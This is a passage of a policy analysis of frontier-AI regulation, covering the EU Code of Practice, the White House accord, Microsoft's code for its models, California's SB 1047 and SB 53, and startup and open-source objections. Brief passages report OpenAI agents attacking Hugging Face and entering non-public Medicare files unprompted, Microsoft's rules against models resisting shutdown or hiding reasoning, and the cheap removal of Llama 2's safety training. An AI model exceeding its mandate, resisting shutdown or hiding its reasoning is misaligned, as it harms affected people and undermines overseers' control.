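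In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left some providers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Cooperation may therefore spare a company some formal questioning, although a company could presumably cooperate without signing anything.

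The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It picked companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Only 28 companies have signed the Copyright chapter, so some of the companies it asked must not have signed. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and can then be fined for not answering.

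The Commission can take stronger measures against companies whether or not they signed the Code. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission has also drafted a procedure for imposing fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fining a company, up to a total of ten years. Companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The article discusses how the draft would apply to Google, which signed the Code, and Meta, which didn't.

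Signing the Code does not exempt a company from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole Code, and in November 2026 the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Signatories do have the advantage that they can answer by pointing to a method the Commission has already accepted.

### The request for a two-year pause

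Other companies accepted that the Act would bind them but asked for a delay. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The pause would have covered both the duties on general-purpose models, due to start the following month, and the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants, then due in August 2026.

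The companies said they lacked clarity and time to prepare. They described EU rules as unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and wanted the Commission to use the pause to simplify them. Their complaint about timing was reasonable. The Act had set a deadline of early May for the Code, but when the letter appeared, a month before the duties began, the Commission had published neither the final Code nor its guidelines on which models the rules covered.

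The Commission declined to delay the rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period. The actual timetable was a little more lenient, since fines start later and older models get extra time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

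Mistral committed to the Code little more than a week after the letter. The two were consistent, since the letter was about when the duties should begin and the signature was about how to meet them. Once the Commission had refused to wait, the duties would apply to Mistral from 2 August whether it signed or not. Mistral had complained that the rules were unclear, so it had an obvious reason to accept the only detailed instructions available, and the publication of the Code had already met part of that complaint. Mistral also sells to European companies and public bodies, which presumably like their suppliers to show compliance in the way the regulator prefers.

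The high-risk rules also help explain the letter. They apply mainly to companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, including many of Mistral's customers. Signing the Code neither postpones nor satisfies these rules, so Mistral could sensibly sign it and still want the pause.

Kaplan cited the same businesses' concerns when he announced Meta's refusal. Meta and Mistral both thought the EU was regulating badly, but Mistral signed the Code and Meta did not. This suggests that the decision to sign depends on more than a company's opinion of the rules. Its need for good relations with European regulators and customers probably matters too.

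### The White House accord

Meta refused to sign the EU Code but has made safety commitments in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document on safety controls for frontier models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU Code in full, are not among the six companies.

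The accord's four points had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. The table shows the four points alongside the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and the closest of the four roles in Measure 8.1 of the EU Code.

| What the accord calls for | Deadline | Closest role in the EU Code |
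|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Risk ownership |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 | Risk support and monitoring |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | Risk assurance |
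| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives the reports | First review by 31 January 2027, as an aim | Risk oversight |

Meta refused to sign the EU Code, which would have required it to divide up responsibility for risk. Fourteen months later, it agreed to divide up that responsibility in much the same way, though not identically, and to hire an outside auditor. Meta is therefore very unlikely to have rejected the Code because it thought such arrangements were unworkable. It may have changed its mind about their value after a summer of incidents, including one of its own, or it may object to them less when no regulator can enforce them.

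Nobody can enforce the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalty for a signatory that has no auditor by January. Some of the wording commits companies only to trying. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

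The administration and the companies defend this voluntary approach on several grounds. Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into, praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing", and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start and said the companies would do more. The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

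Trump's argument about complexity is weak because the accord's third point depends on an outsider being able to judge a company's controls. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave a better argument. He said that technological progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Six companies that meet regularly can revise a shared standard faster than Congress can amend an act, and in 2026 they already had an accord when Congress had not passed an act.

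The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, was broadly favourable to the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the institute, Londono (2026) wrote that the accord offers a path toward a standard of self-regulation and is "in many ways a positive step", but that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

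Critics say the accord leaves too much to the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the arrangement will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

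The audit is probably the weakest part of the accord. An auditor needs a standard to measure against, and the minimum standards due in January are the companies' own. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four points requires the company to publish them. Audits in Illinois will also use companies' own standards, but the public will see a summary. The accord has one advantage, since its auditors should start work about a year earlier than those in Illinois.

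There is also some evidence of how internal controls work under commercial pressure. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, according to company emails that the newspaper saw, and the appropriate security checks did not take place. To address this problem, the accord provides for a separate internal team that reports directly to a board committee. This could help if the committee is willing to delay a product, but the accord gives the committee no outside support for doing so.

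Companies can still be sued under a voluntary system. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Before its flotation, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because nobody knows which laws apply. A company facing a jury might prefer to have followed an official rule, but the accord offers only promises.

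### Microsoft's code for its own models

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. The 37-page document is meant to keep people in control of superintelligence and to guide the company's model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, the models must not resist being shut down or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

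Most of the codes discussed so far set rules for companies, but this one describes how a model should behave, so it works mainly as a target for training. If a Microsoft model resists shutdown, no one can be punished under the code, and Microsoft decides whether the model broke the rules, whether to release it anyway and whether to rewrite the rules. The specific prohibitions are still useful because outside testers can check whether a model follows them more easily than they can check a general promise to be responsible.

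Microsoft also remains bound by the AI Act and has signed the EU Code, so its own code adds to its legal duties. California's law can give such promises legal force if a company includes them in its published safety framework. If Microsoft became subject to that law, wrote its shutdown rule into its framework and then broke it, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The same would apply if Meta wrote the White House accord's commitment to an outside auditor into its framework. Either company could still drop the commitment later, but would have to do so publicly.

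## Why startups and their investors object to rules aimed at larger firms

Most startups will never train a model large enough to fall under California's frontier law, yet startups and their investors have fought such laws at least as hard as the companies the laws would cover. Their campaign began with SB 1047, a California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and, in the version startups fought that summer, describe the model's risks under penalty of perjury.

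The startup accelerator Y Combinator published an open letter against California's SB 1047 in June 2024. Its main complaints, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), were that the bill could hold back open-source AI and "undermine competition". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies among the signatories, some of them in healthcare and finance. In its own letter, quoted by Fortune (2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. In August, the venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA, cited the more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020 in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). At the time, nobody had publicly reported training a model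 above 10^26 operations.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that startups faced no new liability because the bill left out models that cost less than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z; 2024) answered him point by point on 2 August, in the most detailed statement of the investors' case.

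Big companies also opposed the bill, although the investors presented the dispute as a fight between small companies and big ones. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Google told legislators the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against it or members of groups that were. Transformer also noted that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz both owned stakes in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had reasons to oppose the bill on behalf of both large and small companies.

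### Thresholds that fall or that startups outgrow

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million limit "largely meaningless", arguing that even young AI startups routinely spent more than that on training. It cited the many startups, including several in its own portfolio, that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted the cost of a single model, and a startup can raise that much without spending $100 million on any one model.

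The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill applied that threshold only to companies that fine-tuned a model it already covered, but the threshold for a model trained from scratch was 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have covered it.

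The firm was right about the trend, however. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. Our World in Data, using the research group Epoch AI's database, puts the growth for notable models since 2010 at about 4.3-fold. If a developer's largest model takes C operations and its training runs grow at that rate, the time it takes to reach the threshold is:

years to reach 10^26 = ln(10^26 / C) / ln(4.3)

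At the historical growth rate, a developer that starts at 10^25 would cross the compute threshold in 1.6 years, and one that starts at 10^24 would cross it in 3.2 years. Much of that growth came from bigger budgets, so a startup with a flat budget would take far longer. Still, a fixed compute threshold gets easier to cross every year.

Officials could also have lowered the threshold, because SB 1047 would have let a new state agency redefine covered models from 2027. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill put no limits on how the agency did so. The complaint was reasonable, and the legislature addressed it in SB 53 the following year. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but amendments removed this power, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that recommendations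 to the legislature replaced it, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the yearly review behind them as a response to the risk of "scope creep".

The revenue test protects startups more than the compute threshold does. Legislators added it to avoid overburdening smaller companies and later raised it from $100 million to $500 million. As chips get cheaper, a startup can train a model with more than 10^26 operations while its revenue is still below $500 million. A venture investor's other holdings probably don't count as the startup's affiliates, since a minority investor doesn't normally control a startup. Most of the well-funded startups that Andreessen Horowitz worried about in 2024 would therefore escape SB 53's heavier duties even if they trained very large models.

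A legislature can still change which companies its rules cover. On 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives no minimum size for these companies. The wording may be loose, and any bill could keep the revenue test. But the recommendation resembles what startups predicted in 2024, when they said that rules for the largest developers would spread.

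Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Startups got the veto they wanted, but Newsom's reasoning could justify regulating more of them.

### Duties that arrive through a supplier

These laws can affect even a startup that trains no models, through its contracts. Suppose a startup builds a medical note-taking app on a large laboratory's model. The laboratory has to report serious incidents within days, so it may require its customers to report problems even faster. It might also demand records of how people use the app, or make the startup pay for any harm the app causes. The startup has little bargaining power and would probably have to accept these terms.

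The American state laws give laboratories limited reason to pass their duties on to customers by contract. A customer can't publish or follow a safety framework on the laboratory's behalf. Incident reporting is the duty most likely to end up in contracts, and it covers very few kinds of event. Laboratories have more reason to use such contracts in the EU, where developers of models with systemic risk must keep monitoring them after release and may need information from the businesses that use them. Even so, Andreessen Horowitz's letter gives no example of such a contract, and model suppliers restricted what customers could do with their models long before these laws existed.

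Some duties on model suppliers help the firms that build on their models. The AI Act requires suppliers to give these firms information, and at least one trade association for small software companies wanted them to provide more. In its November 2024 response to the first draft of the EU Code, ACT (2024), also called The App Association, asked for suppliers' documentation to include details that a small company can rarely get by asking: a model's intended uses, whether a tool is meant to assist workers or automate their tasks, and whether it complies with the law.

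ACT's response was much milder than the American letters. ACT called the Code "a valuable step toward responsible AI governance", but warned that extensive documentation and copyright reporting could burden small firms disproportionately. It wanted ready-made templates, permission for small firms to redact sensitive information, and requirements that varied with a company's size and a model's risk. It also proposed measuring success by the percentage of form fields that regulators had already filled in on their templates. The final Code includes a standard documentation form. ACT doesn't speak only for small businesses, though, since Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding.

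In the summer of 2025, more than 30 founders and backers of European AI startups signed a letter attacking the AI Act as rushed. Around the same time, Mistral, Airbus and others separately asked the Commission to "stop the clock".

Startups also feared that adapting someone else's model would make them legally responsible for it. Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated this risk when it claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to SB 1047. The bill placed its main duties on whoever did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is over 3 × 10^24, far more than an ordinary startup uses for fine-tuning.

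### Losing access to models

Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 could leave startups without access to the models they build on from other companies. It said developers might keep models out of California to avoid heavy liability, and the attorney general could seek a court order to shut down or delete a model, so that every business relying on it would suddenly lose access.

SB 1047's penalties were large, at 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The perjury clause also worried Andreessen Horowitz, which predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making their statements less informative. The firm also complained that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, but a version of the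 bill from the California Legislature exempted both the safety protocol and the audit report from disclosure. Legislators also dropped the perjury clause in August, but the firm still opposed the bill.

To show that companies withdraw products over regulation, the firm noted that Apple and Meta had both announced they would withhold AI products from the EU. Companies evidently do this sometimes, but Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so its decision is weak evidence of how developers respond to safety rules.

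SB 53 weakens the argument considerably, because its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and it gives the state no power to shut a model down. But the fear of losing access to a model is more credible than it was in 2024, because Anthropic has since withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although under a federal order rather than a state safety law. California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, so a startup that depends on one model would be wise to have a second supplier.

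### Regulating uses instead of models

Some investors object to state AI laws even when those laws make allowances for startups. When Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, acknowledged that it took some account of startups' needs. But he objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI, and that a state had taken the lead on a national market. In June 2025, Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm, attacked New York's RAISE Act as another state law that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead.

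Andreessen Horowitz would prefer the law to punish harmful conduct. A language model can help with a chemistry lesson or a poison, and its developer can't foresee everything customers will do with it. The firm argues that the person who makes the poison should be punished, and American law already forbids people to build biological weapons or break into computers. It adds that American regulation of technology has usually begun when a company sells a product to consumers, which leaves companies free to research and publish before then. SB 1047, by contrast, would have applied even to a developer that never released its model.

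For many harms, regulating how models are used is better than regulating how they are developed. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends on how an employer uses it, and the developer of a general model may know nothing about the employer. A rule on hiring also applies to every model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Punishing people who misuse models works much less well for the disasters that frontier laws address. Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, and no individual could pay for a billion dollars of damage. Prosecutors also need a person who misused the model. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or get into non-public Medicare files, so a law that applied only to users would have done little in either case. The developer was best placed to prevent the attacks, and could have done so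 only before or during them.

Startups that want lawmakers to regulate uses might still object to the resulting rules unless they are light. Far more startups build applications than train models, so rules on applications would affect many more small companies. The EU already has such rules for "high-risk" uses, and European companies asked for a delay to those too.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that nobody has formally introduced, would give the firm part of what it wants. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate model development. Meanwhile, the states have settled on a compromise. CSIS finds that modest state bills that mirror existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

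### Whom the thresholds catch

A rough estimate of training costs helps show which startups the rules could reach. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The table applies the same assumptions to the EU's lower thresholds. These estimates leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and newer chips may do the same work for less money.

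| Training operations | Approximate chip rental | California, revenue of $500 million or less | California, revenue above $500 million | EU, any revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^23 | $140,000 | No duties | No duties | Basic duties, if the model is general-purpose |
| Just over 10^25 | $14 million | No duties | No duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| Just over 10^26 | $140 million | Basic transparency and incident reports | Full duties | Presumed systemic risk |

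The startups' complaint about thresholds is much stronger in Europe than in California. A startup with no sales could cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold after one decent funding round, although it could then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The threshold for basic duties, 10^23 operations, is within reach of almost any company that trains a general model from scratch. According to Andreessen Horowitz's letter, fewer than 10 models exceeded it in 2021 and more than 40 did in 2023.

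A very large company can train an excellent model without reaching California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes the further detail that "in many cases they used considerably less" and relays a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, as California's threshold does.

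The size of one training run is a poor guide to the size of the company, because most of a big laboratory's compute goes on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At the prices assumed above, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about 1.4% of that.

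SB 53 applies to Anthropic as long as it has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that its Mythos and Fable models exceeded that threshold. But if a Claude model used fewer operations than that, Anthropic could legally release it without a transparency report, however capable it was. The EU's strictest duties probably still apply to most of these models, because the EU threshold is only 10^25 operations.

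Other leading developers use much more compute. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. These rankings are uncertain because about half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are recent leading models. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. An outsider who relied on them could easily have misjudged whether a model crossed the legal threshold.

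According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must consider three things when it reviews the law's definitions: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can usually predict their compute, since a company that books 70 million chip-hours knows roughly how much it will use, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Revenue is easier to check, at least for listed companies, but a revenue test misses a rich laboratory with no product. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

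In practice, California uses revenue to separate large developers from small ones and compute to determine which of their models are covered. If efficient training keeps bringing frontier models below 10^26 operations, legislators who want to cover them will have to lower the threshold or judge models by their capabilities. Startups have good reason to expect such a change and to insist on keeping the revenue test. But efficient training also weakens their case for a complete exemption, because a small company that can build a frontier model for less than $140 million can also create the risks that come with one.

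## What open-source developers object to and which duties they can meet

Open-source developers share the startups' worries about cost, but they object mainly to duties that they couldn't meet with any amount of money. A company such as Anthropic runs its models on servers it owns or rents, so it can study its logs, cut off an abusive customer, tighten a safeguard or switch a model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see who is running the downloaded copies or why, and can't correct those copies or take them back.

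Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, complains that policy proposals are too often written only for the hosted arrangement, in which a single company makes a product, decides who gets it and can police what people do with it. Many open-source projects have no such company. Volunteers may maintain the software, and anyone who dislikes their decisions can copy the code and start a rival version.

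This loss of control is part of the appeal of open release, because people who have downloaded software under an open licence can generally keep using it even if the developer changes its mind, goes bankrupt or decides to charge. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asks whether people will own or rent the technology they depend on. Anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 was renting in this sense, because Anthropic could withdraw the model, as it did in June. A law that required every developer to be able to recall its model would in effect prohibit open release.

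The main open-source organisations don't reject regulation as such, and some of their publications on the AI Act offer developers practical help. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* sets out the Act's four exemptions for open source and says that the Act recognises the value of open-source work for research and innovation. A community guide on Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open models, helps developers work out whether the rules for general-purpose models apply to them and how to comply (*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025)).

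### The July 2026 letter

These organisations took a firmer line in the United States, where they faced the threat of a ban on open models. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

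On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft replied with an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the 25 original signatories, including Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Meta and Mistral. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It says open weights also create competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, that defenders against cyberattacks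 need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find flaws that one company would miss. It asks policymakers to fund computing power and shared evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

Almost none of this is an argument against codes of conduct. The letter welcomes rigorous evaluation and doesn't object to safety frameworks or incident reports. But the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with the frontier laws, since these are mostly about catastrophes that haven't happened yet. A developer that waited for harm to be demonstrated would be too late to keep its weights private.

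The long list of signatories is also weaker evidence of what open-source developers think than it looks. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and dozens of others want cheaper models for the software they make. Their commercial interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, but a volunteer who maintains a small model may have quite different concerns.

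OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's wariness of open weights. On the day of the letter, Sam Altman said that he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, and welcomed a post by Nvidia's chief executive, as 杨 reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. OpenAI and Google both signed that weekend. Each had already released open-weight models alongside its closed ones, so neither had to change its business to sign.

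Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, still did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on the company's website, where Anthropic says that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American laboratories from competition but do nothing about criminals and terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

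Amodei supports three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. This slightly overstates the letter's position, which is only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But he gives a serious example of the risk. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well.

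Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology news site Techdirt, argued in Techdirt (2026) that a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hurt cheaper rivals, because testing would catch a dangerous capability however the model had acquired it. He also warned that compulsory testing can turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford.

In his argument about distillation, Masnick overlooks Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war and repression, and no release test would catch a model that an army trained in secret. Masnick is right, though, that the crackdown would raise costs for Anthropic's competitors. Whether his worry about testing is justified depends on where the threshold is set, since Amodei speaks approvingly of proposals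 that exempt less capable models entirely. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but notes that a company with plenty of capital is well placed to take it.

### The AI Act's exemption, step by step

The EU has already tried to write rules that fit open models. Whether a developer benefits from them depends on the model, the licence, what else the developer publishes and how dangerous the model might be.

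These duties apply only to developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission looks for two signs that a model is general-purpose: its training took more than 10^23 operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A small image classifier would not count. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations and would cost roughly $240,000 in chip rental, so a university or a well-funded non-profit could easily be covered.

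The next condition is the licence, which must let people obtain, use, modify and distribute the model. *Navigating the AI Act*, by the accounting firm BDO, explains that the licence can't exclude commercial use or limit the number of users, and that the developer can't charge for access. Meta's Llama licences fail because they set a special condition for very large companies. Many other models that the press calls open-source fail for similar reasons. Developers who make a living selling support for free software should also be careful, since the Act's preamble mentions technical support as one way of monetising an AI component.

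The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but need not publish the training data. The French open-source consultancy inno3 calls this a minimalist definition that guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. A model can thus qualify under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's standard for open source.

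Finally, the model must not pose systemic risk. The table shows what a developer gains by meeting all these conditions and what it loses if its model poses such a risk.

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | The same model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Falls away | Applies |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Falls away | Applies |
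| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Falls away | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Applies |

The exemption is narrower than its name suggests, though inno3's description of it as "largely formal" is a little harsh. It spares developers years of updating documentation, which is real work for a project with no paid staff. But the duties it removes are the ones open developers come closest to meeting simply by publishing their models. They must still have a copyright policy, a requirement that was one reason xAI rejected most of the EU Code.

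Releasing a model openly doesn't prevent a developer from meeting either remaining duty, because both concern how it gathered its data before the release. A project that trained on well-documented public datasets should find the summary fairly easy to write. One that relied on a large collection of uncertain origin will have more trouble, and copyright owners may also use its summary to identify it as a target for lawsuits.

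The open-source exemption exists because openness already gives other firms much of the transparency that the documentation duties would provide. The Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), explain that firms building on a model need to understand its capabilities and limits, and publishing the weights helps with that. The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk because publishing the weights doesn't stop someone from using the model to attack a hospital's computers, and it doesn't reveal what the developer found in its own tests.

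A small amount of extra training can therefore change a developer's duties. Suppose a model has a qualifying licence and was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. If its developer trains it for another 12%, the total passes 10^25 operations and every duty in the table's last column applies, unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

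People download open models largely to change them, so the Act also needs a rule about who is responsible for the changed version. Under the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a modifier becomes the provider only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a third of the original compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this applies only to outsiders who modify a model; the original developer's later versions count as the same model.

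For a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, the calculation is:

9.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 3.2 × 10^25

If that model has 400 billion parameters, a modifier would have to train it on about 13 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, which would cost around $45 million in chip rental. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold.

A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original model took. In that case the guidelines use fixed thresholds, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. If the developer of the 9.6 × 10^25 model kept its compute secret, the threshold would fall from 3.2 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24. Disclosing the figure therefore lets modifiers of that model use almost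 ten times as much compute before they reach the threshold.

A modifier that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

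Open-source developers have good reason to like this rule, but it works poorly as a safety measure. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 each. Such a modification uses far less than a third of the original compute, yet it can affect safety more than spending $45 million on training the model in Finnish. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that the modifier had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but it would then have to find that person, who may have uploaded the model under a false name.

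### Which duties an open-weight developer can meet

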